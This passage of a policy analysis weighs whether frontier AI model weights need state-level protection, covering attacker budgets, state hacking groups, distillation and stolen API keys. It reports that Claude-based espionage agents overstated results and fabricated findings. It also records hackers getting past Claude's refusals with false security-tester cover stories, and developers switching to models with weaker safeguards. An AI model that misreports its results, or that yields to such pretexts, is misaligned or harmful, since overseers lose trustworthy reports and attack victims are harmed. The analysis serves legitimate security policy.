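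An attacker can also save money by ending attempts early. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. If every attempt used its full budget, a success would take an average of 40 million tokens with the small budget and 167 million with the large one. Short attempts therefore suit a gang with many possible victims, while an intelligence service with a single target has to pay for long ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally gain the most from long attempts.

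### Chips or weights, by attacker

RAND's budget for each grade of attacker gives a rough idea of what that attacker could afford. The table assumes that the attacker spends the entire budget on renting servers that cost $40 an hour and run 40 agents each. The results are upper limits, since a real attacker would also have to pay people.

| Attacker | Budget | What it would rent | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
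| Lone amateur (OC1) | $1,000 | 40 agents for a day | Chips and skill, even after a leak |
| Lone professional (OC2) | $10,000 | 40 agents for ten days | Weights |
| Ransomware group (OC3) | $1 million | About 230 agents for six months | Weights |
| State agency (OC4) | $10 million | About 1,200 agents for a year | Weights, then chips for large campaigns |
| Leading state (OC5) | $1 billion | About 39,000 agents for three years | Weights, if SL5 holds |

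A lone criminal would have to wait for someone to leak the weights, and even then an amateur would struggle to set up a server. The hobbyist site CraftRigs describes a way to run the one-trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 at home with one 24-gigabyte graphics card and 256 gigabytes of ordinary memory. This setup requires compressing the model to less than two bits per parameter, which damages its quality, and it produces only 7 to 10 tokens a second. If an attack required generating 2 million tokens, one agent would need two to three days just to write them.

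A capable professional could do much more, since ten days on a full server allows more than 600 runs of 15 hours each. At K3's success rate, about 60 of those runs would succeed against networks like The Last Ones. If the weights leaked, high computing costs would not protect the public from such a person for long.

A ransomware group is clearly limited by access to the weights. One server costs about a fifth of the monthly payroll that Conti's manager reported, and a model running on it could replace some of the people on that payroll. Even three servers would cost less than the payroll. The group would have to keep finding new places to run the model as providers closed its accounts, but criminals already do this with other infrastructure.

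State agencies at OC4 can easily afford the chips for a few hundred agents. Getting the chips may be harder if export controls apply, and a secret service may not want to run its operations on rented machines abroad, where the authorities could inspect them. A small state with money and few hackers could therefore run short of chips if it wanted thousands of agents. Even so, a single server would run more agents than many small cyber units have staff.

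The strongest states have enough chips to run tens of thousands of agents, although their own AI companies compete for the same hardware. Chip supply limits how many operations these states can run at once, but it doesn't prevent them from using a stolen model.

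## Who could steal the weights and who would gain most

RAND designed SL3 to stop crime syndicates, so an attacker who gets past it is probably working for a state. State services already have good hackers and need automated ones less than almost anyone. In the earlier comparison, adding 100 autonomous copies increased a group of 3 more than thirtyfold, but a group of 300 by only a third. If SL3 works as intended, it keeps the weights from the gangs that would gain most from them.

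This mismatch is the main weakness of premise 3, and it remains even if companies fall short of SL3. The report in Daily Sabah put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below that level, and a gang might be able to steal weights from a company below it. But that company could keep the gang out by reaching SL3, so the threat from gangs doesn't justify SL4 or SL5.

The cyber case for state-level security therefore depends on stolen weights reaching an attacker who needs them. A state that can steal the weights might itself be short of skilled people, or a copy might pass from a capable thief to a needier attacker. North Korea, Iran and, in a different way, the strongest states might have such a shortage. A copy could spread through leaks, sales or moonlighting contractors. Both routes fail if the thief can't run the model. The second also fails if the thief has no reason to share the copy and keeps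 it safe.

### North Korea and Iran

North Korea has robbed well-funded targets. In February 2025, according to the FBI, its hackers took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. They compromised a developer at the company that supplied Bybit's software for approving transfers, then altered what Bybit's staff saw on their screens. North Koreans also take remote jobs at Western technology companies under false names, mostly to earn salaries for their government. RAND lists suppliers and planted job applicants among the routes to the weights, so North Korea has practice at two of them. But copying a terabyte out of a guarded system is a different task from getting one false transfer approved, and nobody has publicly shown that North Korea could do it.

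It is less clear that North Korea is short of hackers. South Korea's defense ministry estimated in 2022 that the North's cyber forces had about 6,800 people, though the number who could break into a well-defended company is unknown and presumably much smaller. Most of the money North Korea steals also comes from a few very large thefts. Chainalysis put the 2025 total at about $2 billion, roughly three-quarters of it from Bybit, so thousands of extra break-ins at small firms would add little. A model would be more useful for studying many exchanges and their suppliers at once, and for approaching more employees with fake job offers, one of North Korea's usual methods.

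North Korea could afford to run a stolen model. At $40 an hour, the proceeds of the Bybit theft would pay for an eight-chip server for more than 4,000 years. Sanctions keep the country from buying advanced chips openly, so it would have to smuggle them in or rent them abroad under false names, which its remote workers already use.

North Korea has little reason to give the model away, but it would use the model to do harm itself. It might also demand a ransom, since extortionists routinely threaten to release stolen files and a developer could pay a large sum. Governments would probably urge the developer to refuse, and North Korea might then publish the weights out of spite.

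Iran looks more like a state with too few skilled hackers. It has done serious damage: in 2012 its hackers wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. But many of its operations go after easy targets. In late 2023, hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards broke into American water utilities' industrial controllers that still had the default password. A service with plenty of experts could have attacked harder targets, although it might also have chosen these because they were enough to frighten people.

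A model that works alone would probably do more for Iran than for North Korea. But a service that depends on default passwords is also less likely to steal the weights from a company at SL3, so among the middle powers, too, the state with more to gain is less able to carry out the theft. If Iran did get a copy, it would face the same chip sanctions as North Korea and have less stolen money to spend on getting around them.

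North Korea is the best candidate for a thief that would use the model itself. The threat it poses is a much stronger argument for SL4 than for SL5, because RAND reserves its highest attacker category for the top-priority operations of the strongest states.

### What happened to EternalBlue

A strong state that steals a model has to keep it safe afterward. The best-known case of a state failing to protect a cyber weapon involves EternalBlue, an exploit that the NSA developed against a file-sharing feature of Windows and reportedly used in secret for more than five years. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish NSA hacking tools. Nobody has publicly established who the group was or how it got the tools.

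| Date in 2017 | Event | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| March 14 | Microsoft releases a fix, reportedly after a warning from the NSA | |
| April 14 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | |
| May 12 | WannaCry, ransomware that copies itself from machine to machine, uses EternalBlue. The US and Britain later blame North Korea | More than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries; estimates of the cost run up to $4 billion |
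| June 27 | NotPetya, a data-destroying program that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence, uses EternalBlue and other methods | About $10 billion, by a White House estimate |

WannaCry came 28 days after the leak and 59 days after the fix, which many organizations had not installed. It disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 health service trusts, and the British government later estimated the cost at £92 million. Victims paid the attackers only about $140,000. NotPetya entered through Ukrainian accounting software, then spread far beyond Ukraine. It cost the Danish shipping company Maersk up to $300 million and also hit Rosneft, Russia's state oil company.

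WannaCry is unusually good evidence that the leaked tool made a difference. The security company Symantec found nearly identical versions from February to April 2017, which spread using stolen passwords and reached few organizations. The version released in May added EternalBlue and spread worldwide in a day. The evidence from NotPetya is weaker, because it also collected passwords from the machines it infected and could have crippled many networks without the NSA's exploit.

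One of the world's most capable intelligence services had every reason to keep EternalBlue secret but lost it, and within eleven weeks two other states had used it to cause billions of dollars in damage. A service that had stolen a model's weights might guard them no better. But the precedent doesn't fit the argument about criminal gangs very well. Although gangs used EternalBlue, for instance to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers, states caused the worst damage, and one of those states was already a leading cyber power.

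Weights are also harder to run than an exploit and less likely to leak during use, but a leak is harder to fix. An exploit is a tiny file that runs on any laptop, while a model the size of Kimi K3 needs a server with at least eight expensive chips. A spy has to send an exploit to the victim to use it, and an alert victim can capture it. Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had been using a variant of one of the leaked NSA tools since March 2016, more than a year before the leak, and suggested that the group might have copied the tool from an NSA attack. A model can stay on the thief's own server, so the victim has no copy to capture. Microsoft could fix the flaw behind EternalBlue with one update, but no update disables a leaked model, which can look for other flaws.

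The risk of a leak also grows with the number of holders. If each holder independently had a 5 percent chance of losing its copy in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 5 percent with one holder and about 19 percent with four. The 5 percent figure is only illustrative, but the added risk from each holder makes it worthwhile to prevent a fourth theft even after three have succeeded.

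#### Selling and sharing

A government that steals a model has good reasons not to sell it to criminals, who might leak it, attack companies in its own country, or leave evidence that exposes the theft. It could instead run the model itself and give an ally or a friendly gang an account, as the original developer does with customers. This would be much safer than a sale, because the government would keep the weights to itself and could cut the partner off. Sharing access this way requires only enough chips to serve a few more users.

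China might also pass on a stolen model's abilities for commercial reasons. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion column in The Cipher Brief, argues that a stolen, unreleased American model could help Chinese hackers write evasive malware and find zero-days, and that Chinese developers could distill it into smaller, cheaper models to compete with the company that paid for the original research. Several Chinese companies publish their weights, so a gang could eventually download some of the stolen ability.

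This process could fail at several points. The intelligence service would have to trust a company with its secret, and the company would risk exposure if its new model resembled the stolen one too closely. The company could also distill the model's writing or programming skills but not its hacking skills. Chinese companies can use accounts to distill models that are already on sale, as American agencies accuse them of doing, so stealing a model helps them most when it is unreleased.

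### Contractors who also work for themselves

Governments often hire private hackers, and some of those hackers also steal for themselves. The Chinese group APT41 is the clearest case. The security company FireEye reported in 2019 that the group spied for the state and, since at least 2012, had also stolen from video game companies, largely at night and apparently for its members' own profit. FireEye noticed that the group carried out these thefts with non-public malware that Chinese hackers normally reserve for espionage.

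In September 2020, American prosecutors announced charges against five Chinese members of the hacking group APT41 over intrusions at more than 100 companies and other organizations. The charges included a ransomware attack on a charity that fights global poverty. According to the indictment, one of the men told an associate that his connection to China's Ministry of State Security would protect him unless something very big happened. In 2022 the US Secret Service said the group had also stolen at least $20 million in American Covid relief funds.

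Iranian state hackers have passed access to ordinary criminals. In August 2024 the FBI and other American agencies described an Iranian group that stole data in support of its government and also gave ransomware gangs access to victims' networks for a share of the ransom. The FBI thought the Iranian government had probably not approved the ransomware work, partly because the hackers worried that officials were watching their cryptocurrency payments.

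These cases suggest that weights stolen by a state could be used for crime without leaking to the whole world, because the state's own contractors could commit the crimes. A contractor who is allowed to use a stolen model at work has the skill to run it and a financial reason to use it for crime at home. Such people are few, but a model that works alone could multiply what they do, much as it did for the group of 3.

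How much a contractor could do depends on what the ministry provides. If the ministry gave contractors a copy of the weights, it would have little control over how they used them. If it kept the weights on its own servers and gave contractors accounts, it could read the logs, limit use and punish a contractor who extorted a hospital. A contractor could still abuse an account until someone checked the logs. Stealing the weights from the ministry would be difficult and dangerous, since it would probably be treated as a very serious crime.

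A contractor might steal the weights from the developer and then look for a buyer. i-Soon worked somewhat like this, selling stolen data to one police or intelligence bureau after another. A contractor that did the same with a model could leave several agencies with copies and keep one for itself. Probably few contractors could manage the theft alone, since a firm like i-Soon likely lacks the people and money of an OC4 operation. APT41 is a more plausible thief because it has repeatedly tampered with software before it reached customers, and SL3 is not designed to stop an attacker who combines that skill with a government's support.

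The contractor route has the best precedent among the ways a stolen model could reach criminals. FireEye saw espionage tools used in thefts for private gain. But the known thefts were small compared with WannaCry or NotPetya, and a contractor who wants to keep his wealth and stay out of prison will usually avoid causing a catastrophe that embarrasses his government.

### More footholds for the strongest states

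Even the largest intelligence services have to choose which networks to keep access to. To spy on a network for years, or to be able to sabotage it in a war, a service needs a foothold, meaning a hidden way back in. Somebody has to maintain each foothold when the victim replaces equipment, and judge when to act and when to stay quiet. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argues that this labor limits how many valuable footholds a service can hold.

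Suppose a service has 600 skilled people and each foothold takes two of them full time, so it can hold 300. If a model took over 80 percent of the hours, the same people could hold 1,500. The service would also become less careful with each foothold. An attack that destroys data usually reveals the foothold behind it, and the victim then closes the hole. If replacing a foothold took 30 months of one expert's time, the service would hesitate to use it up. If a model did 90 percent of that work, the expert would need only three months. The Institute expects states to treat access as more expendable for this reason, and to damage each other's systems more regularly as long as they think they can avoid escalation.

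The strongest states have enough chips to run tens of thousands of agents, and they would use a stolen model for their own purposes, so the risk does not depend on anyone leaking or selling the weights. Their potential gain is also large in absolute terms, because 1,200 additional footholds in another country's power and water companies would matter more than 1,200 additional ransomware attacks.

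The gain depends on staying hidden for months, which no published test has shown a model can do. Some footholds need less stealth, however. American agencies reported in 2024 that a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon had kept access to some victims in critical infrastructure for at least five years, and one of its known victims was a small electricity and water utility in Massachusetts. A merely competent model might be enough against a victim with few security staff.

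The Institute itself doubts that the United States and China would want full autonomy early on. Its researchers estimate that the first fully autonomous systems would cost tens of millions of dollars to develop, and they say the advantage might last only months before others caught up. They add that the systems might be unreliable or escape their operators' control. Agencies may therefore prefer individual parts that their people can supervise, such as automated reconnaissance or a small agent that maintains access on its own.

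Cost is a weak reason, given that RAND allows up to $1 billion for a top-priority operation. The preference for control is more convincing, because a mistake inside a rival's defense network could start a crisis. But this preference changes the argument for protecting weights more than it weakens it, because a service that wants a model for only parts of an operation still benefits from the best one available. It would use the model mainly as expert assistance, which helps a large and skilled service most, as the earlier comparison showed. The argument therefore needs premise 4, that stolen weights give a service something it couldn't get from an account, an open model or its own country's AI companies, but it doesn't need premise 1 in its strict form.

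The Institute points out that an intelligence agency can most easily get a strong model without safeguards by asking a domestic developer. It thinks a theft would make sense for China only if Chinese companies had fallen too far behind.

#### Russia

Russia has elite hackers but no leading AI developer, so it has more to gain from a theft than China does. It may also have too few hackers. The Institute attributes the limited effect of Russia's cyberattacks on Ukraine partly to the lack of a large standing force that could keep up a fast pace through a long war. If so, Russia can defeat SL3 and needs more hackers, as premise 3 requires.

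The Institute nevertheless thinks Russia would struggle to use a stolen model, because so many technical specialists left during the war and because of other constraints. This may be right for a large program that trains and improves its own agents, but it is less convincing for a service that only wants to run a stolen copy. Forty agents need one server, and a few good engineers could probably get a model running if they also had the developer's code. Without the code, the loss of specialists would be more serious. Like North Korea, Russia would have trouble buying chips, although it has more companies and trading partners to get them through.

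Russia has more reason to use stolen weights itself than to share them, but it has let ransomware gangs operate from its territory for years. It could easily give those gangs accounts on a state-run copy of the model and revoke them later.

### An ability that elite hackers lack

So far, stealing model weights would give the strongest states only more of the capabilities they already have. The mismatch between who could steal the weights and who would gain most would disappear if a model could do something that no team of human experts can, because the states best able to steal it would then have as much reason to want it as anyone. Encryption became a possible example in December 2026.

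On December 2 the NSA published a joint statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the US president. The agencies announced that American companies working on "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for advanced AI, had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". In consultation with the companies, they assessed that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". They also expected such capabilities to come into widespread use, including by criminals and hostile states. The agencies did not identify the companies or the affected cryptography, or describe the weaknesses.

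The NSA used stronger language in a separate release the same day. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal article, quotes the agency as calling the discoveries, alongside quantum computing, "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The agency told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, add that the NSA's guidance lists several encryption methods to remove from those networks, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies use widely. The NSA does not claim in the guidance that anyone has broken or weakened these methods, and the government does not currently approve any of them for such networks.

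Three days later OpenAI published a joint statement with Anthropic that answered some of the open questions. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws have always existed in the underlying mathematics and don't affect the official post-quantum standards. The companies agreed that the public faces no immediate threat.

Earlier published results were more modest. Anthropic reported in *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* that its Mythos model had made the best attacks on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a standard encryption method, 200 to 800 times faster. No deployed software had to change. Days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic also published theoretical work that lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the mathematics behind some post-quantum methods. An American official told the Journal that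 the warning concerned a different discovery.

If a model can find weaknesses in encryption, a strong intelligence service would gain more from it than a gang. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read once they can, according to Matishak and Martin, and only a state is likely to have a large archive of them. If the model is unreleased, outsiders could get it only by theft, because customers have no access to it. The fix will take years. An executive order from June gives American agencies until 2030 or 2031 to convert their most important systems and until 2035 to finish, and no upgrade protects messages that someone has already collected.

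A spy could steal a discovery without stealing the model that helped to make it. The proof of a mathematical weakness may fill only a few pages, so the spy would need neither the weights nor chips, and limits on outgoing data would hardly slow the theft. The weights would be worth stealing for the next discovery, though finding it might take the thief a large amount of computing and some very good mathematicians. The NSA or a foreign counterpart may also have already known of the weaknesses, since such agencies have long employed mathematicians to look for them and don't publish what they find.

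The public evidence therefore supports only the claim that two companies have unreleased models that helped to find real but not immediately dangerous flaws. That is enough for a developer to treat mathematical ability as a possible reason for state-level security, but it isn't evidence about autonomous intrusion. A trigger based on cyber ranges would miss this ability, because a model could be poor at moving through a company's network and still find a flaw in the encryption that protects that network.

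## What state hackers' use of commercial AI says about demand for weights

State hackers already use American AI models, mostly through accounts opened under false names or with stolen credentials. The best public evidence for premise 4, that weights give attackers something an account does not, is how these hackers use their accounts and what they do when a developer closes one.

### The campaign that ran on Claude Code

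In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation on its own service and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labeled GTG-1002. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) gives the fullest account. The group targeted about 30 organizations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

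The operators built a framework around Claude Code. A person entered a target, and the framework broke the attack into small technical jobs for separate copies of Claude, each of which received only its own job. The operators wrote little malware, relied almost entirely on free security programs, and put their effort into connecting those programs to the model. To get past Claude's refusals, they claimed to work for security firms that were testing defenses.

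Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and the choice of data to take. In one intrusion, Claude spent one to four hours finding, testing and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the attack. In a database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes.

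At the midpoints of those ranges, the operator was busy about 4 or 5 percent of the time, so one person could have supervised 20 or more such jobs at once. That number is probably too high, because the examples leave out the work of building the framework, and Anthropic estimates that people contributed 10 to 20 percent of the total effort.

The operators also had to spend time checking all of Claude's results, because it often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. For example, it reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Stealing the weights would not remove it, because the stolen model would make the same errors.

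The volume and persistence of the activity eventually exposed the group. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. The bans may not have ended the group's access to its victims' systems, since Anthropic found signs that the operators had already passed some of that access to other teams.

Only Anthropic has seen the logs, and its report contains no server addresses or file signatures that would let outsiders test the attribution. Anthropic inferred the 80 to 90 percent figure from the pace and volume of requests. Similar cases since then have made the general picture easier to believe.

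### What each state's hackers used AI for

In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed the accounts of five groups linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The groups had mostly used chatbots to translate documents, research targets and fix simple scripts. The February 2026 edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, from Google's threat intelligence group, still described productivity gains in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development. Townsend (2026) writes in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* that by September Google's analysts were reporting that state-sponsored and criminal hackers increasingly used AI to automate their attacks and run more of them.

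#### China

Anthropic describes a group of Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha, that targeted roughly fifty organizations. Two of the operators were undergraduates, and one of them was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group had Claude search for unknown flaws around the clock, including while its members were away. One workflow, aimed at network equipment, produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Another found several unknown flaws in a major security product, and the operators confirmed them in their own lab.

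Google saw hackers linked to China and North Korea using specialized collections of past vulnerabilities to get better exploits out of AI models, according to Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling*, which covers Google's May report.

#### Russia

The Russian group that rebuilt its malware whenever security products detected it had more than 20 targets, mostly organizations in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. Anthropic's evidence is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments connect to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and spent several days working out the design of a drone's vision system. To reach hotel guests connected with Ukraine, it also compromised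 at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi. AI helped at every stage, from building the phishing sites to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, but a person made each targeting decision.

#### North Korea and Iran

North Korean hackers used AI mainly to research and approach their targets. One group used Google's Gemini to gather intelligence on targets, according to Security Affairs' *Google*. Another targeted cryptocurrency firms in North America and Europe using fake recruiters with AI-generated pictures. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* reports that, after gaining access, this second group changed the settings of its victims' copies of Claude Code so that starting the program could download a backdoor.

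The published evidence on Iran is thinner. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that APT42, an Iranian government-backed group, used AI models to search for official email addresses.

#### Off-the-shelf attack tools

Hackers can now download scaffolds built for attacking networks. The evidence that suspected Chinese hackers were using such tools in August 2026 is incomplete, because the dated cases aren't attributed to China. In a November 13 alert, the FBI dated malicious use of one tool, ARTEX, to at least August, but its public summary, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), attributes that use to "a variety of malicious cyber actors" and names no country. In its November report, covered in the same article, Google said that suspected Chinese spies were among the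 groups testing tools of this kind and that one China-linked group was building its own. Google also described a campaign in which someone used a modified version of PentAGI to scan organizations in Asia from late August to early October, but NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* identifies that user only as "an actor". The Changsha group is firmer evidence that Chinese operators were using autonomous methods around that time.

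The most autonomous tool Google described was exploit_agent, a framework its analysts found on an exposed server. The framework compared the code of popular web applications before and after each security update to work out what the update had fixed, then wrote and launched an exploit. According to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*, Google had never seen attackers automate both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws without human involvement. Coin Insider notes that Google did not describe any intrusion as autonomous at every stage. All these tools were also fairly noisy, which made them easier to detect.

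The framework could use several models, some of them leading commercial ones and others running locally. A scaffold that works with any model would also work with a stolen one, so a thief would have less to build. But its owner can use an open-weight model just as easily.

### Copying abilities through the front door

On September 8, 2026, CISA, the NSA and the FBI published a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. MeriTalk lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu's name abroad). The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok in millions of interactions since at least late 2024, and had spread the requests over many developers, cloud platforms and resellers to avoid detection. They thought the Chinese government was probably aware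 of this. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop models (SecureWorld, *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

Anthropic published its own counts the same month. The totals cover different periods, so they can't be compared directly. Each daily average is a total divided by the number of days in its period.

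| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Account bans slowed this but didn't stop it. Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool of accounts after Anthropic closed one with nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts. Some developers found ways that needed no accounts of their own. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect what the customers typed and received.

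Zhipu targeted cyber skills specifically. Before releasing GLM 5.3, its researchers turned public records of software flaws into capture-the-flag challenges. They started with Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but its cyber safeguards spoiled the results. They then switched to models whose safeguards they considered weaker, using another American company's best model to solve the challenges and Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers.

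Like a stolen copy, a distilled model runs without the original developer's monitoring or safeguards. Anthropic found that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities, including cyber ones, even if the exchanges used to train it have little to do with them. An army or intelligence service could then get the model from a domestic company without risking an officer to steal one. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) evidently thinks the link between Chinese AI companies and the army deserves attention, since its November report on Chinese models has an annex on Zhipu and the Chinese army's Cyberspace Force.

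A distilled copy is usually weaker than the original model and arrives later. Making one also requires access to query the original, and Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which the general public can't use.

### What an account costs a spy

An intelligence service that works through a foreign company's account gives that company a record of its targets and methods. Anthropic learned the online handle of a Russian operator and what two of the Changsha hackers were studying, and it shared intelligence from these cases with the authorities. Such a service also has to expect bans mid-operation and spend effort on cover stories and splitting up tasks.

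State hackers also have reason to distrust a commercial model's answers. The American agencies advised developers to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect malicious distillation. A developer could do the same to a suspected spy, who would have to wonder whether an exploit failed because the model made a mistake or because the developer altered it. The developer could not alter the answers of a copy running on the spy's own server.

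State hackers use American models even though they are monitored, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem that they badly want uncontrolled copies. An attacker who uses an account has shown that they value the model's quality more than the secrecy they give up. That could be because the model is very good, or because they don't much mind being watched, in which case a private copy would add little.

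Suppose an unrestricted version of the best American model is worth 100 to an attacker, and the best open-weight model is worth 60. Being watched subtracts 10 in a routine operation and 50 in a sensitive one. Filters that block the most dangerous requests reduce the value of an account with the American model from 100 to 65.

| | Routine operation | Sensitive operation |
|---|---|---|
| Account without filters | 90 | 50 |
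| Account with filters | 55 | 15 |
| Open-weight model | 60 | 60 |
| Stolen copy | 100 | 100 |
| Gain from stealing if accounts have no filters | 10 | 40 |
| Gain from stealing if accounts have filters | 40 | 40 |

If accounts have no filters, the routine operation uses an account and would gain only 10 from a theft of the weights. The sensitive operation already uses an open-weight model, where the developer can't see it, and would gain 40. So the attackers whom developers catch are those who would gain least from a theft.

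Good filters make the account less useful than the open model, which raises the gain from stealing the weights from 10 to 40 in the routine case. Filters therefore protect the public from account holders but make the weights more attractive to anyone able to steal them. The gain cannot exceed 40, the stolen model's lead over the best open one. These figures leave out the cost of the theft and of the chips.

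The strongest support available for premise 4 is that ordinary accounts increasingly don't provide the abilities that make the models dangerous. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable and best-guarded models, and all the cyber cases in its September report involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. AISI's best results came from models with their safeguards reduced or switched off, so a customer can't buy what AISI tested.

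The same evidence could also support the skeptic. Hackers who had to settle for the second-best models still found zero-days and stole hundreds of gigabytes of data, so they may not need the best one.

### Stolen keys

An account can even be better than the weights if somebody else pays for it. Many attackers use API keys, the long passwords that let a company's software call a model, that they have found in public code or stolen from a victim. The hacker then gets the model and the computing power, and the activity appears to come from the key's legitimate owner. One politically motivated hacker attacked European parties and media for a month using only stolen keys. An affiliate of the ShinyHunters group used a single stolen key for about three weeks.

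NTN24 reports that in some cases this year, the fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in one day. That would rent about a hundred eight-chip servers for a day at $40 an hour each. A thief with stolen weights would have to find such machines, pay for them and hide them, so for a criminal group, stolen keys are a serious alternative to a stolen model. They suit an intelligence service less well, because the developer still has a record of everything done with them, even if it is under the wrong name.

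### Who is missing from the record

Anthropic reports that it banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which it found through automated safeguards and its own investigations. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) puts the share that used AI for offensive tooling, such as malware, at 67.3 percent. Both figures cover only hackers caught on one company's service.

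Such figures leave out at least two kinds of hacker, and counting them would shift the estimate in opposite directions. Some use accounts so carefully that nobody notices. If there are many of them, monitoring does little to hinder hackers in practice, and stolen weights would add less than the published cases suggest. Others, perhaps including the most secretive services, never send anything to a foreign company. They either do without the best models or use open ones, so a private copy of a leading model would be very useful to them. Google's information is limited in the same way, although its Mandiant unit also investigates break-ins at victims and can sometimes find the attackers' tools, whichever model they use.

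GTG-1002 may have belonged partly to both groups. The operators ran the fast, visible phase of the campaign through disposable accounts and apparently left the long-term access to other teams. If those teams avoided American models because they could not risk detection, they are the likely users of stolen weights. But they may equally have preferred to do quiet work by hand.

### The record of stolen weights

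No state is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading closed model. RAND counted two leaks, both of another kind. In 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week somebody posted a copy online. An employee of an early-access customer leaked the Mistral model, according to Mistral's chief executive.

Thieves have taken information other than weights from AI companies. In early 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal discussion forum and copied details of the company's designs, but did not reach the systems where it builds its models. OpenAI believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage. He had copied files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centers while he was setting up a company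 in China.

In February 2026, according to Security Affairs, Google reported that state hacking groups had not breached frontier models, but that private firms and researchers had tried to clone them. The closest thing to an attempted breach since then came from a criminal. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking hacker who had previously robbed hotel booking and financial platforms, then tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into giving up its keys. The hacker attacked about thirty AI companies with similar methods in four days. The stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and the hacker tried more than a dozen routes, all of which failed.

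This is good evidence that some attackers want models they can't buy, though the hacker seems to have wanted to use the model rather than take its weights. Anthropic says other groups also try to reach restricted models through vendors, outside evaluators and programs for trusted customers. An attacker who succeeds this way gets the model with fewer filters and doesn't have to smuggle out a terabyte of data, but their activity still runs on the developer's machines and appears in its logs.

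The lack of confirmed thefts is reassuring only to the extent that the public would have heard of one. A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, so the company may never notice, and a company that does notice may keep quiet. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that a state has already stolen a leading model at 20 percent. If a theft would have become public 80 percent of the time, the silence should lower that estimate to about 5 percent. If it would have become public only 30 percent of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 15 percent. The 30 percent figure seems more realistic, given that Volt Typhoon kept access to some victims for at least five years.

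In April 2026 a group of senators sent identical letters to nine AI companies, with answers due by May 20. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) quotes questions about how each company vets people with privileged access, and how many Chinese nationals have direct or indirect access to its weights. According to the Office of Senator Banks (2026), the senators also asked whether the companies could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models, and whether they had a policy to notify the government when they detect security threats. Since the senators had to ask, we shouldn't assume that officials would know of every attempted theft.

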